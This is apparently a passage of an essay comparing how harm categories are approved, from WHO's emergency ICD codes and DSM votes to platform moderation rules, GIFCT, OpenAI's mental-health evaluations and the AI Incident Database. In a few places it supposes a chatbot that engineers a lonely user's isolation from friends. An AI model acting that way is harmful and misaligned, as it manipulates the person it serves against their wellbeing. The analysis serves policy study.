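WHO has a separate arrangement for diseases that appear suddenly. When it designed ICD-10, it left the letter U free, and it uses codes U00 to U49 to provisionally classify new diseases of uncertain cause. According to a note in *Chapter XXII* of the British National Health Service's online copy, electronic systems can't always accept a new code in an emergency, so WHO added category U07 and its numbered subcategories in advance, without assigning diseases to them. In an emergency, it only has to announce which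 disease one of these codes represents.

Provisional codes can become permanent, because nothing in the code itself forces anyone to return to it. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems 10th Revision* records that Zika virus disease moved from the emergency code U06.9 to A92.5, among the mosquito-borne viral fevers, on 1 January 2019. But SARS, which caused an epidemic in 2003, was still at U04.9 in the 2019 version.

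### Vaping injuries and COVID-19

In the summer of 2019, American doctors began to see severe lung injuries in people who used e-cigarettes. They didn't know the cause. By October, WHO had assigned the code U07.0 to the illness, and the Philippine health department was announcing the code to its own hospitals. *Vaping-related illness included on WHO official disease list* (2019), a newspaper report from that month, gives a working definition that covers acutely ill patients who had used e-cigarettes in the previous 90 days and had no other plausible cause.

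Doctors could use this definition to decide which patients to report without knowing what caused the injury, and their reports could then help investigators find the cause. American investigators soon found vitamin E acetate, an oily additive common in illicit cannabis cartridges, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients. The name "vaping-related disorder" was therefore probably too broad as a description of the cause, since it implicated every e-cigarette, including those containing only nicotine. But the breadth was useful for reporting cases, because a definition limited to cannabis would have left out patients who were afraid to admit using it.

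The United States added the emergency code to its own version of ICD-10 in April 2020, several months after the outbreak had peaked and too late to help with the emergency. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries April 2020 Addenda* (2020) places it under "Conditions of uncertain etiology" and also includes lung injury from "dabbing", or inhaling vapour from concentrated cannabis.

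WHO had to deal with uncertainty about individual COVID-19 patients as well as about the disease. IDB's *WHO Classification* sets out two codes, U07.1 for cases confirmed by a laboratory test and U07.2 for diagnoses based on symptoms or exposure when a test is unavailable or inconclusive. Doctors could use either as a cause of death. A country with few tests could thus report its probable cases without presenting them as confirmed, and researchers could add the two totals or keep them separate.

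WHO's list of updates from April 2020 classes the COVID-19 changes as "Major", to take effect immediately. It also added notes to the existing entries for SARS and for unspecified coronavirus infection, telling coders not to use them for COVID-19, so even a quick decision involved checking the neighbouring categories. WHO's *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024) includes further codes, added as doctors learned more, for a personal history of the disease, long-term effects, an inflammatory syndrome and bad reactions to a vaccine. These separate codes meant that U07.1 could still be used to count infections, although it would have been easier to stretch its meaning to cover everything connected with the virus.

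### Homosexuality and the votes of 1973 and 1974

Nobody doubted that COVID-19 was bad to have, so in that respect it was an easy case. The American Psychiatric Association faced a much harder one with homosexuality, which the DSM's second edition had listed in 1968 as a sexual deviation.

Gay activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970, and in 1973 they put their case to its committee on nomenclature. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the committee, came to argue that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or generally impair a person's ability to function. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself didn't qualify. Those who wanted to remove it could also cite a 1957 study by the psychologist Evelyn Hooker, in which experts examined the psychological test results of 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men and couldn't tell which were which.

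The psychoanalysts Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides led the opposition. They argued that homosexuality came from disturbed relationships in childhood, and that dropping the diagnosis would discourage people from seeking treatment. Their evidence came largely from patients in psychoanalysis, and gay men who were happy had little reason to see an analyst. Testing a classifier only on conversations it has already flagged creates the same sampling bias.

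On 15 December 1973 the association's trustees voted to remove the diagnosis and replace it with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose orientation troubled them. The opponents forced a referendum of the members, who upheld the trustees' decision in April 1974 by 5,854 votes to 3,810.

Critics of psychiatry often cite the referendum as proof that its diagnoses are a matter of opinion. They are partly right, since a vote can't determine whether gay men are more distressed than other men. But the two sides also disagreed about what should count as a disorder, and Hooker's tests couldn't settle that, so somebody had to decide. It is stranger that psychiatrists voted on whether a large group of other people were ill, when that group had influenced the decision mainly by interrupting meetings until the committee agreed to listen. The activists knew many healthy gay people, whom the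 analysts rarely met, so listening to them improved the evidence as well as the politics.

The decision also did not fully settle the question. Until 1987, the DSM kept a diagnosis, under changing names, for people distressed by being gay. WHO's member states did not approve an ICD without homosexuality as a disorder until 1990.

### Gaming disorder and prolonged grief

The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013 with a section for conditions that needed further study. It included criteria for "internet gaming disorder" and "persistent complex bereavement disorder". Researchers could use these criteria, but doctors were not supposed to use them for official diagnoses. The two proposals later had different outcomes.

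WHO included gaming disorder in the version of ICD-11 it released in June 2018, and its member states adopted that revision in May 2019. To be diagnosed, a person must have lost control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and continue despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life and normally has to last at least a year.

Before the release, Espen Aarseth, a games scholar, and more than 20 other researchers had asked WHO to drop the proposal. In a paper published online in late 2016, they argued that the research was of poor quality, that the criteria borrowed too heavily from gambling and drug addiction, and that experts didn't agree on the symptoms. They also expected a moral panic, in which parents and doctors would treat ordinary enthusiastic players as ill. Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018 that patients were already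 asking for help, and that health services were unlikely to provide it for a condition without a recognised diagnosis.

The requirement of serious impairment addresses part of the worry about ordinary players, if doctors apply it, but not the complaint about the research. If a depressed teenager plays all night, the doctor still has to decide whether gaming is the illness or a way of coping with one. Some of the disagreement was about how much evidence to demand while people were waiting for treatment. WHO now requires a category to have sufficient evidence that the condition exists and to be of some use to people who work with the ICD. The two sides weighed these criteria differently.

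The games industry also opposed the gaming disorder category, for commercial reasons. In South Korea, the culture ministry, which promotes the industry, resisted adding it to the national classification, while the health ministry supported it. The dispute that WHO had settled internationally therefore resumed when South Korea considered adopting the category. Players may also come to describe themselves by the new diagnosis, which would be an example of Hacking's looping effect.

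The American Psychiatric Association took longer to approve a grief disorder. Holly Prigerson and other researchers collected evidence that persistent, intense yearning for a dead person differed from depression and predicted later difficulties. In trials by Katherine Shear and colleagues, a therapy designed for grief helped these patients more than one developed for depression. The association added prolonged grief disorder to the main part of the manual in DSM-5-TR, a revision published in March 2022. To qualify for the diagnosis, an adult must have been bereaved for at least a year, have felt yearning or preoccupation nearly every day for the past month, and have at least three of eight other symptoms. The grief must also exceed the norms of the patient's culture.

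Allen Frances, who had led work on the DSM's previous edition, and Joanne Cacciatore, who studies bereavement, were among those who objected to treating grief as an illness. They feared that doctors would prescribe drugs to people who were simply mourning. The therapy results are strong evidence that the category is useful, because they show that these patients benefit from different treatment. They do less to justify the time limit. ICD-11 has the same disorder but requires only six months, so a widow who meets the other criteria eight months after her husband's death has the disorder under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5-TR. Researchers can measure how quickly grief usually fades, but choosing when it becomes an illness also requires deciding whether it is worse to miss someone who needs help or to diagnose someone who doesn't.

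The DSM kept internet gaming disorder in its section for further study, so the same behaviour has an official diagnosis in ICD-11 but a provisional one in the DSM.

### The DSM-5 field trials

Before publishing DSM-5, the association tested whether clinicians could apply its criteria consistently. Darrel Regier and colleagues reported the results in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 2013. The trials involved 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients at 11 academic medical centres in the United States and Canada. Most patients (86%) had a second interview between four hours and two weeks after the first, with a clinician who was new to them and worked independently of the first clinician. Both clinicians conducted their interviews much as they would in ordinary practice.

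The trials gave usable kappas for 23 diagnoses. These are some of them, with the labels that Regier and colleagues used.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | Very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good |
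| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | Questionable |
| Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder | 0.25 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | Unacceptable |

Fourteen of the 23 scored 0.40 or higher. The figure for depression attracted the most attention because depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

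The argument about standards began before the results were published. In January 2012 Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who worked on the trials, wrote that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Spitzer, who had since led the DSM's third edition, and two colleagues objected that earlier editions had aimed higher. Frances accused the association of lowering its standards to excuse poor results, and of cancelling a second round of trials in which it could have corrected the weakest criteria.

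Kraemer's side had a good argument about method. In many older studies, clinicians followed a fixed set of questions, or one watched while the other conducted the interview, so both heard the same answers. Two separate conversations a week apart are a harder test, because a person may mention different symptoms the second time, and they are closer to what happens to patients. The definition of depression had also hardly changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't be the main reason for its low kappa.

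But Frances was right that the trials left a large gap. They didn't measure how consistently the same clinicians would have applied the old criteria to the same patients, so nobody could tell whether the revision had made diagnosis more or less reliable. It also looks bad to announce a lower standard shortly before publishing results that would have failed a higher one. Regier and colleagues did eventually call the 0.2 to 0.4 range "questionable", which is franker than "acceptable".

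The association didn't require a minimum kappa. It dropped mixed anxiety-depressive disorder but adopted disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for severely irritable children, even though its kappa was only 0.25. It wanted an alternative to bipolar disorder, which many psychiatrists thought their colleagues were diagnosing far too often in children. That may have been a sensible choice between two risks, but doctors applied the new category so inconsistently that it might not have made children's diagnoses more reliable.

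These values are a poor guide to the level of agreement a harm category should reach, because the clinicians often heard different accounts from the same patient, whereas labellers of "engineered isolation" would read the same transcript. A kappa of 0.28 on identical text would be much more worrying than it was for depression.

### Borrowing the procedure for machine-proposed harms

Much of WHO's proposal form would suit a category suggested by a safety classifier. A classifier can't declare a conflict of interest or answer a reviewer's question, so a named person would have to adopt the suggestion and submit it. For "engineered isolation from friends", that person would supply a definition, evidence of harm and an estimate of how common the cases are. They would also state how these conversations are classified now; Llama Guard 3 labels most of them "safe". ProGuard supplies only a name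 for each category, so the person submitting it would still have to do nearly all of this work.

Separate scientific and statistical reviews would help too. One group could read the conversations and judge whether they share a harmful feature, while another checked which existing categories would lose cases and whether old and new counts would still be comparable. Neither review is designed to decide what should happen to a user. An ICD code can affect a patient's treatment or insurance, but it doesn't interrupt a conversation as a safety classifier can. Approving a harm category for counting should therefore not automatically approve it for blocking.

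Provisional status is probably the most useful thing to copy. A company could reserve a few empty codes and make sure its customers' software records them without acting on them. It could then assign one to a new harm within hours and, as WHO did for COVID-19, separate confirmed cases from suspected ones. It should also set a date by which to drop the category or make it permanent, given how long SARS has kept its emergency code.

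The ordinary timetable would be too slow for a safety classifier. Anthropic expanded its list of refusal categories within about three months, and a proposal to WHO might not have reached a committee in that time. The volume of proposals would also be a problem. NCVHS heard that MSAC had advised on 56 proposals in 2023, double its previous output. A classifier running on millions of conversations could suggest that many names in a minute, and someone would have to merge or discard most of them before a committee saw the rest.

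People who run scams with a chatbot will read a published definition and look for wording that falls just outside it, much as attackers learned from Anthropic's blocks. WHO does not face this problem with viruses, because publishing a definition does not help a virus escape diagnosis. The risk of evasion is a reason to keep some details of detection private, such as thresholds and test examples. It is a weaker reason to hide the definition itself, because honest users need to know what they may not do.

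The evidence is the hardest part to reproduce. When the psychiatrist cites a study of chatbot-reinforced delusions, doctors at another hospital can look for similar patients and publish any disagreement. The conversations behind "engineered isolation" would be on one company's servers, and the company would have a duty not to publish them. It might let outside reviewers read a sample in confidence, but it would still control which conversations they saw. WHO asks for references to peer-reviewed papers or official meetings, so a company's private logs would not qualify.

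## Approval by the company that enforces the rule

A company can adopt a category of harm for its own product without peer-reviewed papers to support it. Facebook and OpenAI each decide which harms to act on, write the definitions, and train the people and classifiers that apply them. A pattern that one employee notices can become a rule for more than a billion people without anyone outside the company agreeing.

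### From a noticed pattern to a rule

In Facebook's early years, moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people. They also took down anything else that made them feel bad. In 2009 an employee, Dave Willner, wrote most of a new rulebook of about 15,000 words. He replaced value judgements with things a moderator could observe, because forty moderators told to delete racist posts would disagree about which posts were racist. When Facebook trained a team in Hyderabad, India, its list of features that made a picture too sexual still ended with an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the team was removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

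New rules often began with posts that the rulebook didn't settle. Moderators could pass a difficult post to a supervisor, who could pass it on to lawyers and policy staff at headquarters. Facebook also gave some posts to several moderators, and a supervisor reviewed the post if they disagreed. Meta, as the company is now called, describes a weekly review of enforcement problems. If staff find a type of harmful content that the rules don't cover, they work with outside experts to revise the policy.

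Facebook made these decisions at its Product Policy Forum. According to the company's *Product Policy Forum Minutes* (2018), policy staff from 11 offices held the meeting every two weeks with lawyers, counterterrorism specialists, product managers and others. An issue normally came up twice. Someone first gave a short "heads up" that the team planned to work on it. After consulting people and analysing data, specialists presented options and a recommendation. Facebook (2019) added that staff read academic research before the meetings, and promised to publish the minutes.

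The slides from 30 July 2019, in Facebook's *Product Policy Forum* (2019), show one proposal at the recommendation stage. Staff had noticed more posts promoting diet supplements and cosmetic procedures, especially from influencers on Instagram. Facebook restricted weight-loss advertisements but not ordinary posts, so an influencer could make claims that an advertiser couldn't. After 21 outside consultations, staff offered four changes:

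1. Hide posts that sell or promote these products and procedures from people under 18.
2. Do that, and also delete posts that combine a claim of "miracle weight loss" with a commercial offer.
3. Make those deletions only on Instagram.
4. Delete all posts that sell or promote diet supplements or cosmetic procedures.

They recommended the second, and Instagram announced it that September. Research hadn't established which supplements were safe, and under this rule reviewers didn't have to decide. Half of the rule was also easy to check, since a discount code is either in the post or not. According to the slides, "miracle weight loss" would be harder to define.

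Those consulted included supplement trade associations, which had an obvious interest in the result. The slides list the kinds of organisation consulted but don't name any. Meta says it consults through private conversations and typically doesn't release names. WHO, by contrast, requires anyone who proposes a change to ICD-11 to give their name and declare conflicts of interest.

After a decision, staff have to write detailed guidance, train reviewers in several countries, and gather labelled examples for a classifier. A rule can be lost during this work. In 2017 Facebook wrote an exception that let users discuss the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdish armed group PKK. The company failed to transfer the exception to a new review system in 2018, and didn't notice for three years, until an Instagram user appealed against a removal. A classifier trained on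 reviewers' decisions from those years would have learned the rule without its exception.

### Intimate images, 2015

At the end of August 2014, someone published nude photographs stolen from celebrities' online accounts, and thousands of people shared them on a Reddit forum. Victims and legal scholars had already campaigned for years against former partners posting such pictures of ordinary women. On 24 February 2015, Reddit's executives announced a ban starting on 10 March. Twitter and Facebook changed their rules within days of the ban taking effect, and in June Google agreed to remove such pictures from its search results when the person shown asked.

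Reddit's definition covered sexual images of a person posted without that person's permission. The definition describes the harm well but is hard to apply, because permission isn't visible in a photograph. A picture that a couple published themselves can look just like one taken from a stolen phone. Reviewers therefore depended on complaints. In 2017, Facebook began matching new uploads against pictures it had already removed. It announced a classifier for finding unreported ones in 2019, four years after the rule, but a trained employee still checked what the classifier found.

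Few people opposed the idea that companies should remove these images, so the later disputes were about the name and the method. Campaigners objected to the term "revenge porn" because many people share such pictures for money or amusement rather than revenge. In 2017 Facebook tested a scheme in Australia in which people who feared exposure sent the company their own intimate photographs so that it could recognise and block copies. Critics disliked the idea of an employee looking at the pictures. A later service, StopNCII, solved this by creating the digital fingerprint used to recognise each picture on the person's own device.

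Face-swapping software then produced sexual pictures of events that had never happened. In February 2018, Reddit widened its definition to include faked images. In the terms used for proposed categories, this was an old harm by a new means, and Reddit could close the gap quickly because it controlled its own wording.

### "Coordinated inauthentic behavior", 2018

Before the 2016 American election, Russian operatives ran Facebook accounts that posed as American activists. Many of their posts would have been acceptable from a real American, so a classifier that judged one post at a time had little to detect. Facebook's security staff needed a category for group behavior. In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described "coordinated inauthentic behavior" as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

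The definition gave investigators a reason to remove a whole network without judging its opinions, but it also left them a great deal of discretion. In June 2020, for example, teenagers and fans of Korean pop music coordinated to mislead the organisers of a Trump rally in Tulsa by reserving seats they didn't intend to use. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek wrote soon afterwards that platforms hadn't explained where the boundary lay between acceptable and prohibited coordination.

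Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who left Facebook in 2020, found in 2018 that an administrator of the Honduran president's page was running hundreds of other pages disguised as people, which added likes and comments to the president's posts. She complained that Facebook took almost a year to remove them. A clear definition wouldn't have prevented the delay, because the company also chose which networks to investigate first.

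By then Facebook had tied the category to fake accounts, which made it more precise but left out people using real accounts who organised to break the rules. In September 2021 the company announced a separate category for "coordinated social harm" and applied it to part of Querdenken, a German movement against COVID-19 restrictions. Outsiders had no document like WHO's published proposal that they could use to check whether Facebook needed a new category or could have widened the old one.

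### The shared terrorism database, 2021

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share hashes, which are numerical fingerprints of pictures and videos. A company that removes a terrorist video can add its hash to a shared database, and the others can search for copies on their own services.

The founders of GIFCT's hash-sharing database had no agreed definition of terrorism, so they limited the database to material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. They later made an exception for videos that attackers recorded of certain attacks. *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (GIFCT, 2021) describes material that these rules excluded. Members could share hashes of the video that a gunman made while attacking two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, but not of his manifesto,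 even though another gunman cited it as an inspiration months later. The manifesto was excluded because its author wasn't on the UN list and the database didn't accept PDF documents.

About 93% of the hashes concerned groups on the UN list, mostly Islamist ones. A human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT reported that the people it worked with widely believed this reflected bias in counterterrorism. When the assessment came out in July 2021, GIFCT had already interviewed every member company and commissioned papers from outside researchers about widening the database.

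GIFCT could widen the database by using more government lists or by describing behaviour. Using more lists would show outsiders exactly which groups were included, but some governments list journalists and opposition parties as terrorists. Describing behaviour would avoid that problem, but instructions for making explosives also appear in forums about fireworks. GIFCT chose three fairly narrow additions: attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications, and links that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had flagged. According to GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash now qualifies if it concerns a group on the UN list, comes from an attack that triggered GIFCT's emergency procedure, or meets these new criteria.

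Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the plan would bring in groups including the Proud Boys, the Three Percenters and neo-Nazis. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a larger database would lead to more mistaken removals and that GIFCT needed to become more transparent and accountable.

At first, the change did little to alter the overall balance of a database that had grown for years under the old rule. GIFCT's *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025) counts about 408,000 distinct items, of which about 200 relate to PDFs. The change could still matter, because attackers have written few manifestos and a single one can circulate widely.

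Llansó's worry about mistakes is harder to dismiss. Member companies can record whether they agree with the label another company gave a hash, but only about 2% of hashes have any such feedback. Most of that feedback agrees with the label, though the hashes members comment on may not be a random sample.

Adding a hash doesn't remove content automatically, because each member applies its own rules to the matches. This sensibly keeps the category separate from the rule for acting on a match, but the separation protects users less at a small company with no terrorism specialists, which may simply trust the label. A working group later reviewed the criteria, and VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* reports that GIFCT planned to carry out the group's recommendations during 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 39 members at the end of that year. Anthropic had joined,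 while X, formerly Twitter and a founder of the shared category, had left to concentrate on its internal safety work.

### Meta's hate-speech rules, January 2025

Companies can also withdraw protection. On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta narrowed its hate-speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". It dropped an explicit ban on comparing women to household objects. Citing political and religious debate, it also added an exception that lets users allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Under the exception, Meta's reviewers had to leave up posts calling homosexuality a disorder, a classification American psychiatrists had voted to drop half a century earlier.

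Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the company had restricted opinions that people could express on television or in Congress, and that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. An error rate that high is a serious problem, and Meta also stopped searching automatically for less severe violations, which should reduce the rate. But mistakes in applying a definition are a reason to improve enforcement and don't show that the definition was wrong. The decision to permit claims that gay people are ill was a value judgement.

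The New York Times reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had prepared the changes over several weeks with a small group. Meta says that whenever its policy team revises the rules, it consults affected people and posts a summary. But MediaPost's *Safety Council To Meta* reported that Meta's Safety Advisory Council, a group of outside advisers formed in 2009, had complained in a letter that Meta hadn't consulted it. Meta had held 21 consultations over diet pills, but it evidently treated that process as optional for this much larger decision.

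### OpenAI's mental health categories

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding two categories to its standard safety tests for future models: emotional reliance on AI, and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The second category overlaps with the contested condition called AI psychosis. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm.

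The company describes five steps: define the problem, measure it, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or product, and measure again. It defines concerning emotional reliance as a pattern of use in which, for example, someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

Of the categories described so far, this one is closest to the lonely user's case, although it concerns the user's attachment and not the chatbot's persuasion. OpenAI addressed the chatbot's behavior separately in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It made explicit that they should respect and support users' real-world relationships. A chatbot that urged someone to drop all their friends would clearly break that rule.

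OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them helped with this work. They wrote ideal answers, rated responses and advised on the approach. OpenAI says the clinicians it consulted validated its choice of problems, but it doesn't say they had a vote.

| Area | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o |
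|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

The shares are OpenAI's estimates of how often possible signs of each problem appear, but the user figure for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. The last column comes from clinicians' ratings of more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

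A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce the 0.01% estimate for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that small differences in method can greatly change the results, but it gives no error rates for its detection. The "subject deserves attention" on the strength of these estimates, but they are too uncertain to show whether a problem is growing.

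The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair, but raw agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often they rated a response as undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if they rated half the responses undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated a fifth undesirable. The clinicians were also judging whether the model had answered well. Two psychiatrists could agree that a reply was sensible while disagreeing about whether the user was unhealthily attached to ChatGPT, so the figures don't measure agreement about which cases belong in the new category.

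OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports automated test results for the two new categories. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, the share of acceptable responses rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% for mental health. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the low August scores don't describe ordinary use, but they suggest that the company had released a model with weaknesses its standard tests didn't measure.

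The October scores are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because OpenAI used its definitions both to teach the model and to measure it, and used language models as graders. A model can learn to satisfy a definition that experts would dispute. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, and they show a smaller improvement, although they compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o.

Failing a test affects a model's developers, but OpenAI also acts on what it detects in live conversations. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Switching models suits categories whose boundaries are still this uncertain, because a false alarm harms the user much less than it would if it led to a blocked answer or a banned account.

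### The Oversight Board as an outside check

Meta is unusual in having an outside body, the Oversight Board, that publishes opinions on its rules. The Board, which Meta funds through a trust, began hearing cases in 2020. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. When Meta asks, the Board can also issue an advisory opinion on a whole policy, which Meta must respond to publicly but doesn't have to follow.

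Meta largely accepted the Board's opinion on "shaheed", an Arabic word that people often translate as "martyr". The company had treated the word as praise whenever someone used it for a person on its list of dangerous individuals. Under this rule, the word led to more removals than any other word or phrase. Staff began reviewing the rule in 2020 but couldn't agree on a change, and Meta eventually asked the Board. In March 2024 the Board replied that the word has several meanings and that Meta should end the blanket ban. It recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta agreed to do this in July.

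The Board's December 2022 opinion on "cross-check" was less successful. The programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta removed them, and harmful posts often stayed up during that review. The definitions of harm were the same for everyone, but the action rule depended on who had posted. The Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme largely around its business interests. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the 32 recommendations at least in part, but refused to label the protected accounts, arguing that labels could make them targets. That risk may be real for some people, but the argument is less convincing for heads of government, and without labels the public can't tell who benefits.

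The Board's rulings on individual cases can also undo a policy. At the 2019 forum that discussed diet products, staff reported 63 outside consultations on politicians' posts and recommended presuming such posts newsworthy unless the risk of harm outweighed the public interest. Facebook adopted this presumption but, despite the extensive consultation, dropped it in June 2021, after the Board reviewed Trump's suspension and said the same rules should apply to all users.

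The Oversight Board issues an advisory opinion only when Meta asks for one, and Meta didn't ask before narrowing its hate-speech policy in January 2025. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but they had already been in force for more than three months.

### The case for company approval, and against it

The best argument for letting companies approve their own categories is that they can act while the harm is happening. Reddit gave two weeks' notice of its ban on intimate images, whereas a proposal to WHO can wait 19 months for a decision. A company can also correct a bad definition quickly, as Reddit did when faked pictures appeared.

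Companies have evidence that nobody else can collect. Only OpenAI could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance, and a committee without its data would have had to work from clinical cases and news reports. OpenAI can also retrain the model that causes the problem, so it makes sense to expect the company to fix it, and therefore to give the company some authority to decide what needs fixing.

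The company that enforces the rule also has a financial interest in what counts as harm. City AM's *ChatGPT* says that OpenAI has to balance safety against engagement and the pressure to make money. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening and sees no friends may be a loyal customer, and OpenAI decides when that loyalty becomes unhealthy. A company can also have commercial reasons to define harm broadly, because advertisers and users leave a service that becomes unpleasant. But those reasons are stronger for harms that customers and journalists can see, and an unhealthily attached user may never complain.

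Political pressure is a further problem. A government that can't pass a law against certain posts may ask a platform to remove them under the platform's own rules. In the Öcalan case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta report how many such requests it receives and what it does about them. The timing of the January 2025 changes suggests that pressure can also lead a company to remove less. Kaplan's arguments might have been sincere, but outsiders have no minutes or list of rejected options to help them judge whether those arguments were decisive.

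A company that changes its rules quickly leaves little time for objections. When Meta changed its hate-speech policy, the people who lost protection had no draft to comment on, and most of them probably learned of the new rules from the news.

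## Incident databases, where rival category lists coexist

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, stores each event once and lets different groups label it from their own lists of categories. Nobody has to approve a category for everyone, because no user loses a post or an account over a label in the database. People who only record incidents can therefore put off agreeing on a definition, while a company that removes posts needs one before its reviewers can start work.

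### One event, several lists

The database began at the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and has both companies and civil society groups on its board. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, recalls that in 2018 the Partnership's members considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition. They didn't reach agreement because they were divided over whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people. Such a group was unlikely to agree on a single list of harms.

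McGregor therefore separated facts, such as a report's date and source, from classifications. Each group's tags have their own namespace, which keeps them apart from other groups' tags, and the taxonomies compete for attention. At first the incidents didn't have titles, because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on the wording. The design drew partly on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each publicly known software flaw a number. Other organisations use the number to attach severity scores and analyses.

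Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. An editor then decides whether it describes a new event or adds to an existing record. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, with harm or near harm, that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system. By the end of July 2026 the database had reached incident 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

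Suppose a newspaper reports the lonely user's case and an editor accepts it. The table shows how five lists would probably classify it. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

| List | What it sorts | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's harm taxonomy, second edition | Harms | An intangible harm outside the three types it names |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The system's purpose, technology and technical faults | A language model for conversation, perhaps with no technical fault |
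| MIT's causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | AI, unintentional, after release |
| MIT's domain taxonomy | Areas of risk | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker's severity scale | How bad each of 13 kinds of harm was | Psychological harm, from negligible to catastrophic |

These labels can all be right, because each list was made to answer a different question. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, consider it useful to have several taxonomies for this reason. They are more worried about competing definitions of "incident", since those determine what a company must report.

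The AI Incident Database can also preserve disagreement between annotators who use the same category list. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes an automatic camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. One annotator might label this disappointment and another emotional distress. A single agreed label would hide that difference, but the database also displays an individual CSET annotator's labels as a separate taxonomy.

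### What the editors still decide

The AI Incident Database still requires each list to be of "sufficient quality and completeness", according to its *List of taxonomies*, although the contributors remain responsible for the content. The editors also have their own tags for who or what an event harmed. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide added the tag "Epistemic integrity" for events that damage an audience's ability to know or reason from reliable information.

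The editors first decide whether something is an incident, and that decision limits every list applied afterwards. In 2023 more than 99% of the reports were in English, and most came from the news. If no journalist heard that the lonely user's friendships had ended, the case would appear on none of the five lists. A study showing that chatbots slightly isolate thousands of people would probably be filed as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or pattern without an identifiable event.

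Contributing a taxonomy is also much easier than applying it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had labels from Goals, Methods, and Failures. Any comparison of the two taxonomies would have left out most of the database.

### From ten harm categories to thirteen

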